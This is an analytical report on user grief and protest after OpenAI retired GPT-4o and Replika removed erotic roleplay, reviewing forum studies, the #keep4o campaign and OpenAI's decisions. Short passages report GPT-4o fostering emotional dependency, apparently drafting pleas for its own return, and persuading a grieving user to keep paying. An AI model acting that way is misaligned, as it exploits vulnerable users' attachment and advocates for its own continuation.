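When OpenAI moved existing chats to GPT-5 in August 2025, users who identified their companion with its history kept most of what mattered to them. Those who identified it with GPT-4o's manner still had the transcripts, but the new replies seemed to come from someone else. Keeping GPT-4o without the chat history would not have satisfied everyone either. Lin argues that a fresh GPT-4o could not have replaced one with months of conversation behind it, because the relationship lay in the accumulated history.

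Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found many of the same beliefs in a much larger collection of posts for *"Death" of a Chatbot*. They used a language model to search five Reddit forums for posts about the end of an AI companionship, then read about 800 of them. Many users saw the companion as separate from both the company and the model. One wrote that they had started "on GPT" and that the companion was "now running in Kindroid", a rival app. When a reply sounded out of character, some blamed the standard model for interrupting, as if the companion were still there behind it.

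Users' beliefs about whether the change was reversible also affected what they did next. Those who thought it was reversible tended to try one repair after another. One kept loading archives of old conversations into a chatbot, though the result broke down each time, and described the cycle as an addiction. Poonsiriwong and colleagues write that users who considered the loss final were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept that it was over.

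The evidence for this is mixed, which weakens the case for a clear ending. The researchers' table of common patterns lists repeated attempts at repair as the usual response even when the user considers the loss permanent. They also found that users who spoke of the companion as a person expressed more intense grief. But they judged both from the wording of the same posts, and someone who writes about a "partner" will probably also use the language of bereavement.

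### Replika's removal of erotic roleplay

In February 2023, many Replika users felt they had lost their companion, although they still had the app. On 3 February, the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave Luka, Replika's developer, 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without warning them.

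Erotic roleplay was a subscription feature, and about half of Replika's users were in what the app called a romantic relationship with their companion. A companion that had returned a user's advances the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Users on the free plan, who had never had the feature, also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. Users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

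On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let only people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version, which included erotic roleplay. According to the blog Sex and Psychology, long-time users found the restored feature tamer than the original.

De Freitas and colleagues measured the reaction by collecting 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. They used automated classifiers to label the emotion in each post.

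| Posts in Replika forums | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts that mention mental health problems (share of all posts) | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts that mention a refund (share of all posts) | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points. Over the same dates in 2022 it fell by one point, so the rise was not seasonal. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that the classifier labelled as sad. Of these, 65 clearly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion altogether.

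Other writers cite the rise in posts about mental health more often than any other figure. *Alignment Is Not Enough* presents it as part of the first causal evidence that altering an app can damage users' mental health. The number of posts rose fivefold, but from only four, and De Freitas and colleagues themselves say that the forum data cannot establish causation. The update may also have drawn distressed people who had not posted on the forums before, which would explain some of the increase. After the update, refunds came up about five times as often as mental health, so many users were also angry as customers.

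To test cause and effect, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. The users then rated on a 100-point scale how much they would mourn. The average was 8 when nothing had changed and 51 when the companion had turned cold. That second average fell to 39 when the company also let users return to the old version. The researchers concluded that letting people revert helps, but that avoiding this kind of change helps more.

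An update can cause some mourning even when users agree that it improves their companion. In a further experiment with 302 users, those who imagined that their companion understood language much better had an average mourning score of 21, compared with 14 for no change. The average rose to 40 when the imagined companion was both more capable and in love with 600 other people. These results suggest that even users who believed OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was an improvement could have missed the old model. They also suggest that a change in capability alone causes much less distress than a change in how the chatbot treats the user.

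In both experiments, people predicted their feelings, which they may do badly. A survey of 120 Replika users has the same weakness, although it measured mourning separately from disappointment. Users expected to be about equally disappointed at losing their Replika or their favourite app, at 75 out of 100 for each. Their expected mourning was 75 for a pet, 64 for their Replika and 47 for a favourite brand.

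### How serious the harm is and how long it lasts

Together, these studies are good evidence that the distress was sincere. People described it in similar terms after different changes by different companies, and Banks's participants described it to a researcher rather than on a forum where they could expect sympathy and attention. But none of the studies clinically assessed a group of users before and after a loss, so they cannot show how many became ill or how many would have become ill anyway.

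There is even less evidence on how long the distress lasts. De Freitas and colleagues report that negative posts remained unusually common on all but one day for nearly a month after the Replika update. Their data stop at the end of February, 26 days after the order, so the distress may have lasted longer. The data also end before Luka restored the feature, so they cannot show whether the restoration helped. Banks questioned people within days of the Soulmate shutdown. Hollis (2026), in *Tinged with Heartbreak*, corresponded for months with an autistic businesswoman who had lost her Replika companion of six months to a faulty update, but a single case cannot show how quickly most people recover.

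Volunteers' reports could overstate or understate the distress that losing a chatbot causes, so a count of posts gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of people affected. People who are very upset have more reason to post than those who easily switched to another app, but some of those who were hurt stay silent. A former Replika user told Dazed, for *What happens when your AI girlfriend dies*, that few people want to discuss such losses because of the stigma attached to using companion chatbots.

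Distress after a loss also doesn't show whether the relationship was good for the person. Someone who has lost a real source of support will feel terrible, but so may someone whose dependence on a chatbot was harming them, as it harmed some of the people in Laestadius and colleagues' study. Withdrawing a model may harm the first person and help the second in the long run, even though both could write similar posts in the week after the withdrawal.

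## What the Keep4o protesters wanted and why they organised

Many people who lose a chatbot companion grieve in private or try to recreate it elsewhere, but GPT-4o's users also organised. They posted under a shared hashtag, signed petitions, threatened to cancel their subscriptions and demanded explanations from OpenAI. Most of the evidence about their aims comes from two studies of posts on X, one covering nine days of the protest and the other eight months.

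### The protest of August 2025

Lai collected the public English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and brought it back. Including replies, she had 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten kinds of content, such as treating the model as a companion or using it to get more work done.

About 13% of the posts (192) expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model as a tool. About 27% (402) expressed attachment to it as a companion, and 6.3% (93) expressed both. About two thirds expressed neither.

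The 13% figure overstates how much people wrote about work. Only 55 posts, or 3.7% of the total, mentioned productivity. Far more of the "instrumental" posts (143) were labelled "personal relevance", meaning the model made the user feel valued, confident or understood. Feeling understood by a chatbot seems closer to attachment than to productivity.

Some users described damage to their work. One, who had treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its removal without notice "a huge blow". Others found GPT-5 less creative, or disliked its manner so much that they did not care whether it was smarter. OpenAI later wrote that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks such as "creative ideation" to another model. Users who wrote about attachment often treated the companion and the model as inseparable, and one wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

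Lai's percentages are shares of posts, not accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts. One account posted 79 times, while more than half posted only once.

### Loss of choice and reactance

ChatGPT's subscribers had been free to pick GPT-4o from a menu, and some objected to losing that freedom whatever they thought of GPT-5. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent who snatches away a child's plate. These objections fit the theory of reactance, set out by the psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966, which holds that people are motivated to resist when someone takes away a freedom they had. Later experiments suggest that people resist open compulsion more strongly than a constraint that arises passively.

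Lai suspected that the loss of choice had turned private complaints into a protest about rights. If so, posts that mentioned this loss should also contain more talk of rights, consent and user control. She tested this with a program that searched each post for phrases on several lists. One list covered three grades of lost choice, from a sudden change ("without warning") to an explicit removal of choice ("can't choose") to coercion ("forced"). Others covered the language of rights and the language of grief, friendship and betrayal.

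| What the post said about choice | Posts | With language of rights | With language of grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loss of choice | 1,399 | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Any loss of choice | 83 | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| Explicit removal only | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Coercion | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

Posts that mentioned any loss of choice were 1.85 times as likely to use the language of rights as posts that did not (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). They were also 1.44 times as likely to use the language of grief, but this result is compatible with no difference (0.91 to 2.28). Lai concludes that loss of choice was associated with claims about rights but not with grief. The two intervals overlap substantially, so this contrast is less certain than the separate results suggest.

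Posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights more often than other posts, but only because of those that described coercion. Lai's percentages imply that 83 posts mentioned a loss of choice and that 23 of these used the language of rights. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced", 16 (51.6%) used it. Only 7 of the other 52 (13%) did, slightly below the rate for posts that did not mention a loss of choice. Lai calls the jump to 51.6% suggestive because it is based on so few posts.

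The phrase lists also missed about nine-tenths of the posts in which the two human coders saw a loss of choice. Lai's accuracy figures imply that the coders found roughly 670 such posts, or 45% of the total. By that estimate, people wrote about losing a choice more often than about either work or attachment, although the test of reactance used only 83 posts.

Reactance would explain the results, but other explanations are possible. The two measures overlap in meaning, because Lai lists "removed without consent" as an example of coercion and "consent" as an example of rights language. People who already think in terms of rights may also be more likely to choose the word "forced". And Lai formed her hypothesis while reading the same posts she tested it on.

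In their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), campaigners go well beyond Lai's finding when they write that a user "whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the collective resistance". Lai's ratio compares posts that all carried the protest's hashtag, so it cannot show what made anyone join.

### Japanese and English reactions

Lai's sample was entirely in English, and attachment may have been more prominent in other languages. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts were more varied. About 9% contained insults (compared with 1% of the Japanese posts), 8% criticised matters such as how the platform was run (compared with 1%), and 32% fitted none of the categories (compared with 14%), often because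 they were memes or in-jokes.

Naito attributes the difference to culture, citing research that East Asians tend to define themselves through their relationships, while Westerners tend to see themselves as more independent. But Naito did not measure how the people posting saw themselves, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

Naito's coding rules may also have widened the gap. They excluded jokes that showed no lasting attachment and put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotional tone. The hard cases in English tended to involve sarcasm and memes, while those in Japanese tended to involve unclear emotion, so the rules would have pushed the two groups' results in opposite directions. One person and a language model did all the coding. A difference of 40 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it may partly reflect these rules or differences between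 the people who use X in each language.

### Reasons and demands over eight months

Wu tracked the hashtag in all languages from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts by 6,270 authors in 38 languages, excluding replies and reposts. Posting reached a first peak in August, rose again during later disputes, and was highest around the retirement in February. Wu excluded posts that were too short or unclear to interpret, which left 57,419.

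Wu separately classified people's demands and their reasons for keeping GPT-4o. About 40% of the posts (22,879) gave a reason, and a post could have up to two.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
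| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

No single reason dominated. Posters again cited practical help much less often than their relationship with the model or its manner. The last row is 4.5% of all the posts Wu classified, close to Lai's 3.7% for productivity, although the two categories differ.

Most posts that made demands asked for something besides getting the model back. Of these 27,560 posts, 15,947 did not ask for access at all, while 5,132 asked only for access.

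| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain itself, respond and take responsibility | 46.3% |
| Restore or maintain access to GPT-4o | 42.1% |
| Stop routing and other interventions in the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| Give users control over which model they use | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatising GPT-4o's users | 12.9% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 12.2% |
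| Provide fair notice, transition and replacement | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model for the long term, for example through open weights | 3.5% |
| Compensate users or offer other redress | 1.1% |

Wu's rules probably make access look less important than it was. They did not count a hashtag alone as a demand, even though "#keep4o" is itself a demand to keep the model, and people who used it had little need to repeat the request elsewhere in the post. The table is therefore better evidence of what else people wanted than of how much they wanted access to GPT-4o.

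Among the protesters' demands, accountability came first and compensation last, even though many of the protesters were paying customers. People were also arguing at the time about routing, short notice and OpenAI's public statements. Some demands about stigma responded to remarks by OpenAI staff. Wu records that a technical employee who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon.

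Wu wrote the categories but used GPT-4o mini to assign posts to them. The checks on the model's accuracy are unfinished. So far, one person and five language models have recoded the reasons in 200 posts. The person agreed moderately to substantially with the models' majority on the six main reasons. Nobody has yet tested the coding of themes or demands this way, and almost 23% of the classified posts fitted none of Wu's eight themes.

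An earlier analysis indicates how much the results depend on the coding. In May 2026, three months before Wu's preprint, the #Keep4o Community's campaigners (2026) published a case file that covered 61,846 posts from the same months, apparently the same collection. The most common reason was a trusted relationship, at 36%, almost exactly Wu's later figure. But the case file gives 18% for the lack of an equivalent replacement, compared with Wu's 28%. Its percentages also imply that only about 14,000 posts gave a reason, about 9,000 fewer than in the preprint. The importance of the relationship therefore looks fairly reliable, but the order of the other reasons could change again.

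### The community's own survey

The same case file summarises a survey of 645 people that Duchesne and Xu prepared for OpenAI and the justice departments of California and Delaware. The survey is advocacy as well as research, since the campaigners use it to argue for restoring GPT-4o.

Many respondents used GPT-4o to cope with a disability or health condition. Of those with disabilities, 65% called it a significant or essential aid. Among autistic respondents, 90% said it worked as a "cognitive bridge". Three quarters of users said their relationships with other people improved while they had stable access. Of the respondents with health conditions who had tried an alternative, 95% said no other model could replace GPT-4o, and everyone who had tried GPT-5.2 said it did not meet their accessibility needs.

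Surveys of ordinary customers are rarely unanimous, so the result suggests that this one mainly reached people who already wanted GPT-4o back, while those who had moved happily to GPT-5.2 either did not hear of it or saw no reason to answer. The campaigners also compare the model's effect on mental health with that of antidepressants, but the survey asked people to rate their own lives before, during and after stable access. Unlike antidepressant trials, which compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, the survey had no comparison group.

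The answers are still useful as testimony about uses that don't fit well under "work" or "companionship", such as organising thoughts or preparing to speak to other people. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), cites a Forbes report that some autistic users were especially upset by OpenAI's treatment of the model. How many people used GPT-4o for these purposes is unknown.

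### Protesters and ordinary users

Posts under #keep4o show what campaigners said, but not how common their views were among GPT-4o's users. The posts could have looked the same whether nine in ten users had switched to GPT-5 without complaint or most had disliked the change and said nothing. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag, except to argue with those who did.

The number of participants doesn't settle the question either. The 6,270 authors in Wu's data are a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, but most of those users had never deliberately chosen GPT-4o. It would be fairer to compare them with the people who used it regularly. OpenAI put this group at 0.1% of users per day in January 2026, a figure that campaigners dispute. Even if both sides agreed on its size, only a survey of a random sample of the group could show how many felt a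 loss.

The #Keep4o Community gives much higher figures, claiming more than 300,000 posts in the first three weeks and over a million in total. Wu excluded replies, quote posts and reposts, so the full number was certainly above Wu's count of 61,846. According to IANS's *Users mourn the loss of their 'romantic' companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, a news agency report based on a WIRED article, Lai also gathered over 40,000 English-language posts from August to October 2025. Neither count confirms the claim of a million posts, and the people whose posts Wu counted wrote almost ten each on average.

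The reasons people give in their posts may also differ from their motives. Lai points out that users write for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or outrage. Someone who has seen OpenAI employees mock attachment to a chatbot may instead prefer to write about consumer rights, even if they mostly miss the conversations. Wu therefore doesn't treat the stated reasons as a full account of people's motives.

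### Why users petitioned more than they left

In 1970, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers respond to a worsening service. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Lai reviews later research on online platforms, which found that protest is more likely when leaving is difficult and when the company makes decisions alone, with few ways for users to influence them.

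GPT-4o's users could not get the model back by switching to another company, because only OpenAI supplied it. A subscriber who moved to Google's Gemini would still have been without GPT-4o, and would also have lost the habits and saved conversations built up in ChatGPT. Staying and complaining left open the possibility that OpenAI would bring the model back, which it did within days in August 2025.

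Users' beliefs about their companions made it even harder to leave for another service. Lai found that Keep4o supporters usually saw their companion as tied to GPT-4o and OpenAI's platform, so they would have seen a copy elsewhere as someone else. She argues that this left speaking out as their only option. Nearly half of the 598 replies in her sample were addressed to Sam Altman (231) or OpenAI (60), who could reverse the decision.

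Wu's figures fit this explanation. Only 2.32% of the classified posts (1,331) were mainly about alternatives, such as switching to another service or reaching GPT-4o through the API. Yet 28.2% of the posts that gave a reason said that nothing could adequately replace GPT-4o. Most people who wrote about other models were explaining why those models were inadequate, and few were discussing which one to switch to.

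But people who stayed were also more likely to use the hashtag. A user who cancelled in August and was content with Gemini had no reason to post #keep4o in February, so the low share for alternatives doesn't show that few people left. Only OpenAI knows how many subscriptions it lost. Some users certainly did leave, and among the former users in the community's survey, 97% gave routing as a reason for leaving and 80% gave it as the main one.

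Days before GPT-4o's retirement, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to build their own replacements. This gave them something to use while they continued to protest.

Caswell (2026), in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*, describes QuitGPT, a youth-led boycott that objects to OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. Its supporters can act on that objection by deleting the app and using a competitor's. Leaving made less sense for Keep4o's supporters, who were often just as angry with OpenAI but wanted GPT-4o, which only OpenAI had.

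### Petitions, cancellations and letters

The main petition, "Please Keep GPT-4o Available on ChatGPT", predates the first removal. 量子位 reports that it opened on Change.org in April 2025 and asked OpenAI to keep the model as an option in both ChatGPT and the API. That September, users discovered that they were being routed to a different model when they had selected GPT-4o, and another petition then asked the company to stop.

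The announcement of 29 January 2026 revived the original petition. On 16 February, three days after the retirement, La Opinión's *Adiós a ChatGPT 4o* (2026) reported more than 21,000 signatures. TechRadar's *« On l'a perdu »*, written at about the same time, said that number could seem small next to the millions of people who use ChatGPT every day.

Campaigners also threatened to cancel their subscriptions together. In a press release on 10 February, the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore GPT-4o in the app, release the text-only weights of the retired models and publish a signed apology. If OpenAI had not agreed by the end of 12 February, they would begin a "Global Cancellation Strike" the next day. In Hirschman's terms this was mainly voice rather than exit, because the campaign had more leverage while its supporters could still cancel. One obvious weakness of the threat was that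 OpenAI could expect to lose many of these subscribers anyway, since it was about to remove the model they were paying for. Some users posted screenshots of their cancellations, but there is no reliable count of how many took part, and OpenAI went ahead with the retirement.

In the press release, the protesters also asked the Federal Trade Commission (the American consumer protection agency) and the Senate's banking committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving its customers. They warned investors that the strike would damage the brand. Their central accusation was that Altman had promised in 2025 to keep the model available or give plenty of notice, but OpenAI gave only 15 days. They also claimed that OpenAI had planned the removal all along and made the promises to protect its holiday revenue, but their evidence for this is mostly the order of events.

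Chinese users ran a parallel campaign. ChatGPT is blocked in China, so they reached it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, which also draws on WIRED's reporting, describes online communities whose members threatened to cancel their subscriptions and publicly criticised Altman. Some wrote to Microsoft and SoftBank, two of OpenAI's investors. They may have turned to investors because a local consumer authority probably wouldn't help with a service that isn't officially available in China.

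Sixth Tone, an English-language publication based in Shanghai, reports that the mood in these communities changed between the two removals. In August 2025 people were shocked and fought to get the model back, while in early 2026 protest gave way to despair and mourning. One woman, who posted a funeral video for her companion, had wanted to cancel her subscription once he was gone, but she kept it because GPT-4o wrote that she should think of the new model as their child. Campaigners claim that after the announcement OpenAI instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as positive and safe. This claim is unverified. Such an instruction might explain the reply, but a model that tends to comfort its users could also have produced it without one.

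### The campaign after the retirement

Some supporters kept campaigning after 13 February. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, with several hundred paper cranes and printed messages from users whom GPT-4o had helped. In May, the #Keep4o Community sent its case file to several OpenAI teams and asked for a written answer within three weeks. It proposed that subscribers pay an extra fee for a frozen version of GPT-4o with a daily usage limit.

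Other supporters focused on preserving the model. A petition of 2 February asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research. In late July, a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, asked for the weights of the March 2025 version under a licence that also allowed commercial use. At a minimum, it wanted OpenAI to promise publicly not to delete them. On 7 October, a long-standing supporter proposed an archive policy for retired models, under which OpenAI would release the trained model but keep its training data and methods private.

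The demands became more modest over time, but less steadily than 量子位 suggests when it describes a retreat from "give it back" to "don't delete it". Protesters asked for both access and weights in the February press release, then returned to asking for access in the May case file. Different groups seem to have pursued different aims at the same time, with no single leadership to decide between them.

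Preservation drew much less visible support than access. By 11 October 2026, the main petition had 23,930 signatures and the February petition for open weights had 472. The larger petition had a long head start and much more press coverage, so the ratio of about 50 to 1 exaggerates the difference in demand. But Wu also found that only 3.5% of the posts that made a demand mentioned long-term preservation. Most supporters wanted to talk to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which the weights alone would not let them do.

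The main petition grew slowly after the retirement, gaining fewer than 3,000 signatures between mid-February and October, compared with more than 21,000 before that. The campaign still had active members, and it trended on X again in October as OpenAI prepared to shut down the oldest GPT-4o snapshot in the API. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded to the later demands, and the restoration of August 2025 remained the movement's only victory.

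Users have since taken the same approach to other parts of ChatGPT. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire two older voice modes on 11 December. A Change.org petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asks the company to keep one of them, Standard Voice Mode, with its nine original voices, alongside the replacement, Live Voice. Its organisers want users to be able to choose between the two, and stress that they are not asking OpenAI to withdraw the new mode or stop innovating.

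## Why OpenAI reversed the first removal but not the second

The Keep4o campaign won its only concession in its first week, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers. The company said it would watch how many people used the model before deciding how long to keep it. In January 2026 it announced that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and this time it retired the model despite the protests.

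### The concessions of August 2025

OpenAI said it made the first removal to simplify ChatGPT. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace every other model in ChatGPT "so users don't have to pick depending on each task". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave the same reason in an interview that Heath reported in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*. Turley said that most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only ever used the default model, and that ordinary users found choosing among several models overwhelming.

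OpenAI made its first concession about a day after the launch. Around noon in California on Friday 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, and "will watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison 2025). In a list of repairs to GPT-5, he also promised Plus users twice as many GPT-5 messages and explained that the "autoswitcher", which decides which version of GPT-5 answers, had failed for part of Thursday and made the model seem "way dumber" (Willison 2025). Some of the first day's complaints were therefore about a fault that OpenAI could fix without restoring GPT-4o.

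Subscribers had to turn on a setting that showed older models before they could use GPT-4o again, and some could not find it. Dana (2025), in *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, complained that many Plus users, including those in the Czech Republic, never saw the option, and that the model disappeared again on 9 August even for people who had switched it on. This is one user's account, but it may help explain why people kept protesting after Altman's promise.

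On 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the model picker by default for all paying users, including Team, Enterprise and Edu customers, VentureBeat reported. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again. Turley told Heath that users would get a warning "just like we do in the API", and said that not keeping GPT-4o "at least in the interim" was a "miss".

Free users gained nothing from either concession. They lost GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived and never got it back, according to Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown*. Altman did not explain in his posts why OpenAI treated them differently from subscribers. Subscribers could cancel, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to satisfy them first. Leaving free users without a model picker also kept ChatGPT simple for people who never chose a model, as Turley wanted.

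Altman and Turley never promised to keep GPT-4o permanently. The phrases "watch usage" and "in the interim" suggest that they saw the restoration as temporary. Many subscribers understood it differently. Dana, for instance, took Altman's words as a promise of long-term access.

### Altman's reasons and his unease

Altman apologised for how OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, but he did not argue that it was the better model. At a dinner with reporters on 14 August, described in Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, he said the company had assumed almost everyone would welcome an upgrade and had not considered the relationships some people had formed with the older models. He had felt "not an ounce" of grief himself. He admitted that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Fortune, 2025). Altman himself decided to restore GPT-4o, according to an OODA Loop extract from The Verge's account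 of the dinner. About an hour before the dinner, OpenAI had also updated GPT-5 to give it some of GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI seems to have given way to an angry minority while ChatGPT as a whole was growing. Turley told Heath that usage had risen since the launch, and Altman told the reporters at dinner that API revenue had roughly doubled in 48 hours. These are the company's own claims, and overall growth could have hidden cancellations among GPT-4o's admirers.

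Within days of the removal, Altman explained his worries in a long post, which Kellogg (2025) copied in full in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. He called it a mistake to withdraw models suddenly when users "depended on" them in their work. He was more ambivalent about emotional attachment, which he thought felt stronger than attachment to earlier technologies. He was glad that many people used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach, provided that it helped them towards their own goals. He worried about users who felt better after each conversation while ChatGPT drew them away from their long-term well-being, and about those who wanted to use it less but felt unable to. He was also "uneasy" at the prospect of people trusting it with their most important decisions.

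Others at OpenAI were more alarmed. Kellogg also copied posts by roon, the employee who later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned". He wrote that strange things were happening in conversations with GPT-4o, on a scale he had not realized until OpenAI tried to withdraw it. He had received many messages asking for its return, and he thought GPT-4o had clearly written some of them.

Altman estimated that "way under 1 percent" of users had an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT, according to Barchart. He did not say how he arrived at the estimate. In the same interview, he said "hundreds of millions" of other people had got used to ChatGPT supporting them and validating certain things.

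OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's safety risks before it restored the model in August. In a post quoted by Willison from the week before GPT-5's launch, the company acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Safety concerns may have contributed to the second removal, but they did not prevent the earlier restoration.

### The decision of January 2026

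In its 29 January announcement, OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro users needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities, more support for creative work and settings for tone. OpenAI now wanted to concentrate on the models most people used, because it had made these improvements and most usage was on GPT-5.2.

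The announcement included no evidence that GPT-4o's remaining users found the new models good enough. ABP Live's *OpenAI May Kill ChatGPT-4o For Good, & Users Are Furious About It* reports that Altman had recently admitted that GPT-5.2 wrote less well because OpenAI had concentrated on coding, reasoning and mathematics. This weakens the company's case, because OpenAI had cited creative work as an example of what subscribers needed more time to move to a newer model.

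OpenAI was still changing GPT-5.2's manner as GPT-4o's retirement approached. Its release notes describe a 22 January update that made the default personality more conversational. On 10 February, three days before GPT-4o's last day, another update made the replies "more measured and grounded in tone". People who missed GPT-4o's exuberance may not have seen this as an improvement. One user quoted by Mint already found GPT-5.2 patronising and complained that it kept trying to calm things down.

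The 15 days' notice was also short by OpenAI's own standards. The company retired two versions of GPT-5 on the same day as GPT-4o, but it had announced their retirement in November (Thurrott, *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February*, 2026).

| Model | Where | Announced | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first removal | ChatGPT | Same day | 7 August 2025 | None |
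| GPT-4o, second removal | ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 | ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5 (Instant and Thinking) | ChatGPT | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About 3 months |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-5.1 | API | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 182 days |

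OpenAI told developers in November that they would lose the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, ten weeks before it told people who used the model in the app. Turley had said that app users would get advance notice as developers did, but their notice was about a sixth as long. After the first removal, Casey Newton had argued in his newsletter Platformer that people need at least several months to move from one model to another (*Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*).

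OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in organisations' Custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks after individual subscribers lost it. It later let Enterprise and Edu workspaces turn on certain other older models for a limited period while they adapted their work, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. The company seems to have treated disrupted work as a better reason for delay than attachment to a model's personality.

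Altman said little about the retirement in public. When he appeared live on the podcast TBPN a week before it, a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman did not address the retirement directly, saying only that relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concept and were something "we got to worry about more."

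### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI wrote that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day, but it didn't publish a count or define "users", and press estimates of the number vary. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* multiplied 0.1% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 800,000 people. Quiroz-Gutierrez used an estimate of 100 million daily users and got 100,000.

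OpenAI's figure most naturally means that 0.1% of the people who opened ChatGPT on a given day chose GPT-4o. If so, multiplying it by weekly users gives too high a number, because many of them don't open the app every day. The result, 800,000, would be right only if all 800 million weekly users did, or if OpenAI had compared a day's GPT-4o users with the whole week's users. The lower estimate correctly uses a daily total, but that total is an outside estimate.

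A daily count also misses some people who didn't use GPT-4o every day. If 200,000 people each talked to it every other day, OpenAI would count about 100,000 on an average day, but all 200,000 would lose a model they used regularly.

The total behind the 0.1% figure also presumably included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o because only paying users had the model picker. If a fraction p of the day's users paid, the share of paying users who chose GPT-4o was 0.1% divided by p.

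OpenAI's announcement did not give the percentage of daily users who paid, so the percentages here are assumed. If 5% of the day's users paid, the 0.1% who chose GPT-4o made up 2% of paying users (0.1% ÷ 0.05). If 10% paid, the share was 1%, and if 2.5% paid, it was 4%. GPT-4o could have attracted at least a tenth of paying users only if no more than 1% of the day's users paid. Subscribers probably use ChatGPT more often than free users, so the percentage who pay is likely to be higher among daily users than among all accounts. That would make GPT-4o's share of paying users smaller than an estimate based on all accounts.

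Under these assumptions, 1% to 4% of the people who could choose GPT-4o did so, which is 10 to 40 times the published figure of 0.1%. OpenAI's claim that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 would still be true, but the published figure made the remaining demand look smaller than it was.

Some users also argued that OpenAI had itself reduced demand for GPT-4o. ABP Live quotes one who said that usage had fallen only because GPT-5.2 was the default and GPT-4o was behind a paywall. The objection has force, because OpenAI had made usage the test of how long to keep the model after taking decisions that were bound to lower that usage. Free users could not return to GPT-4o, and new users might never have tried it. From September, routing also sent some messages to other models even when a subscriber had selected GPT-4o.

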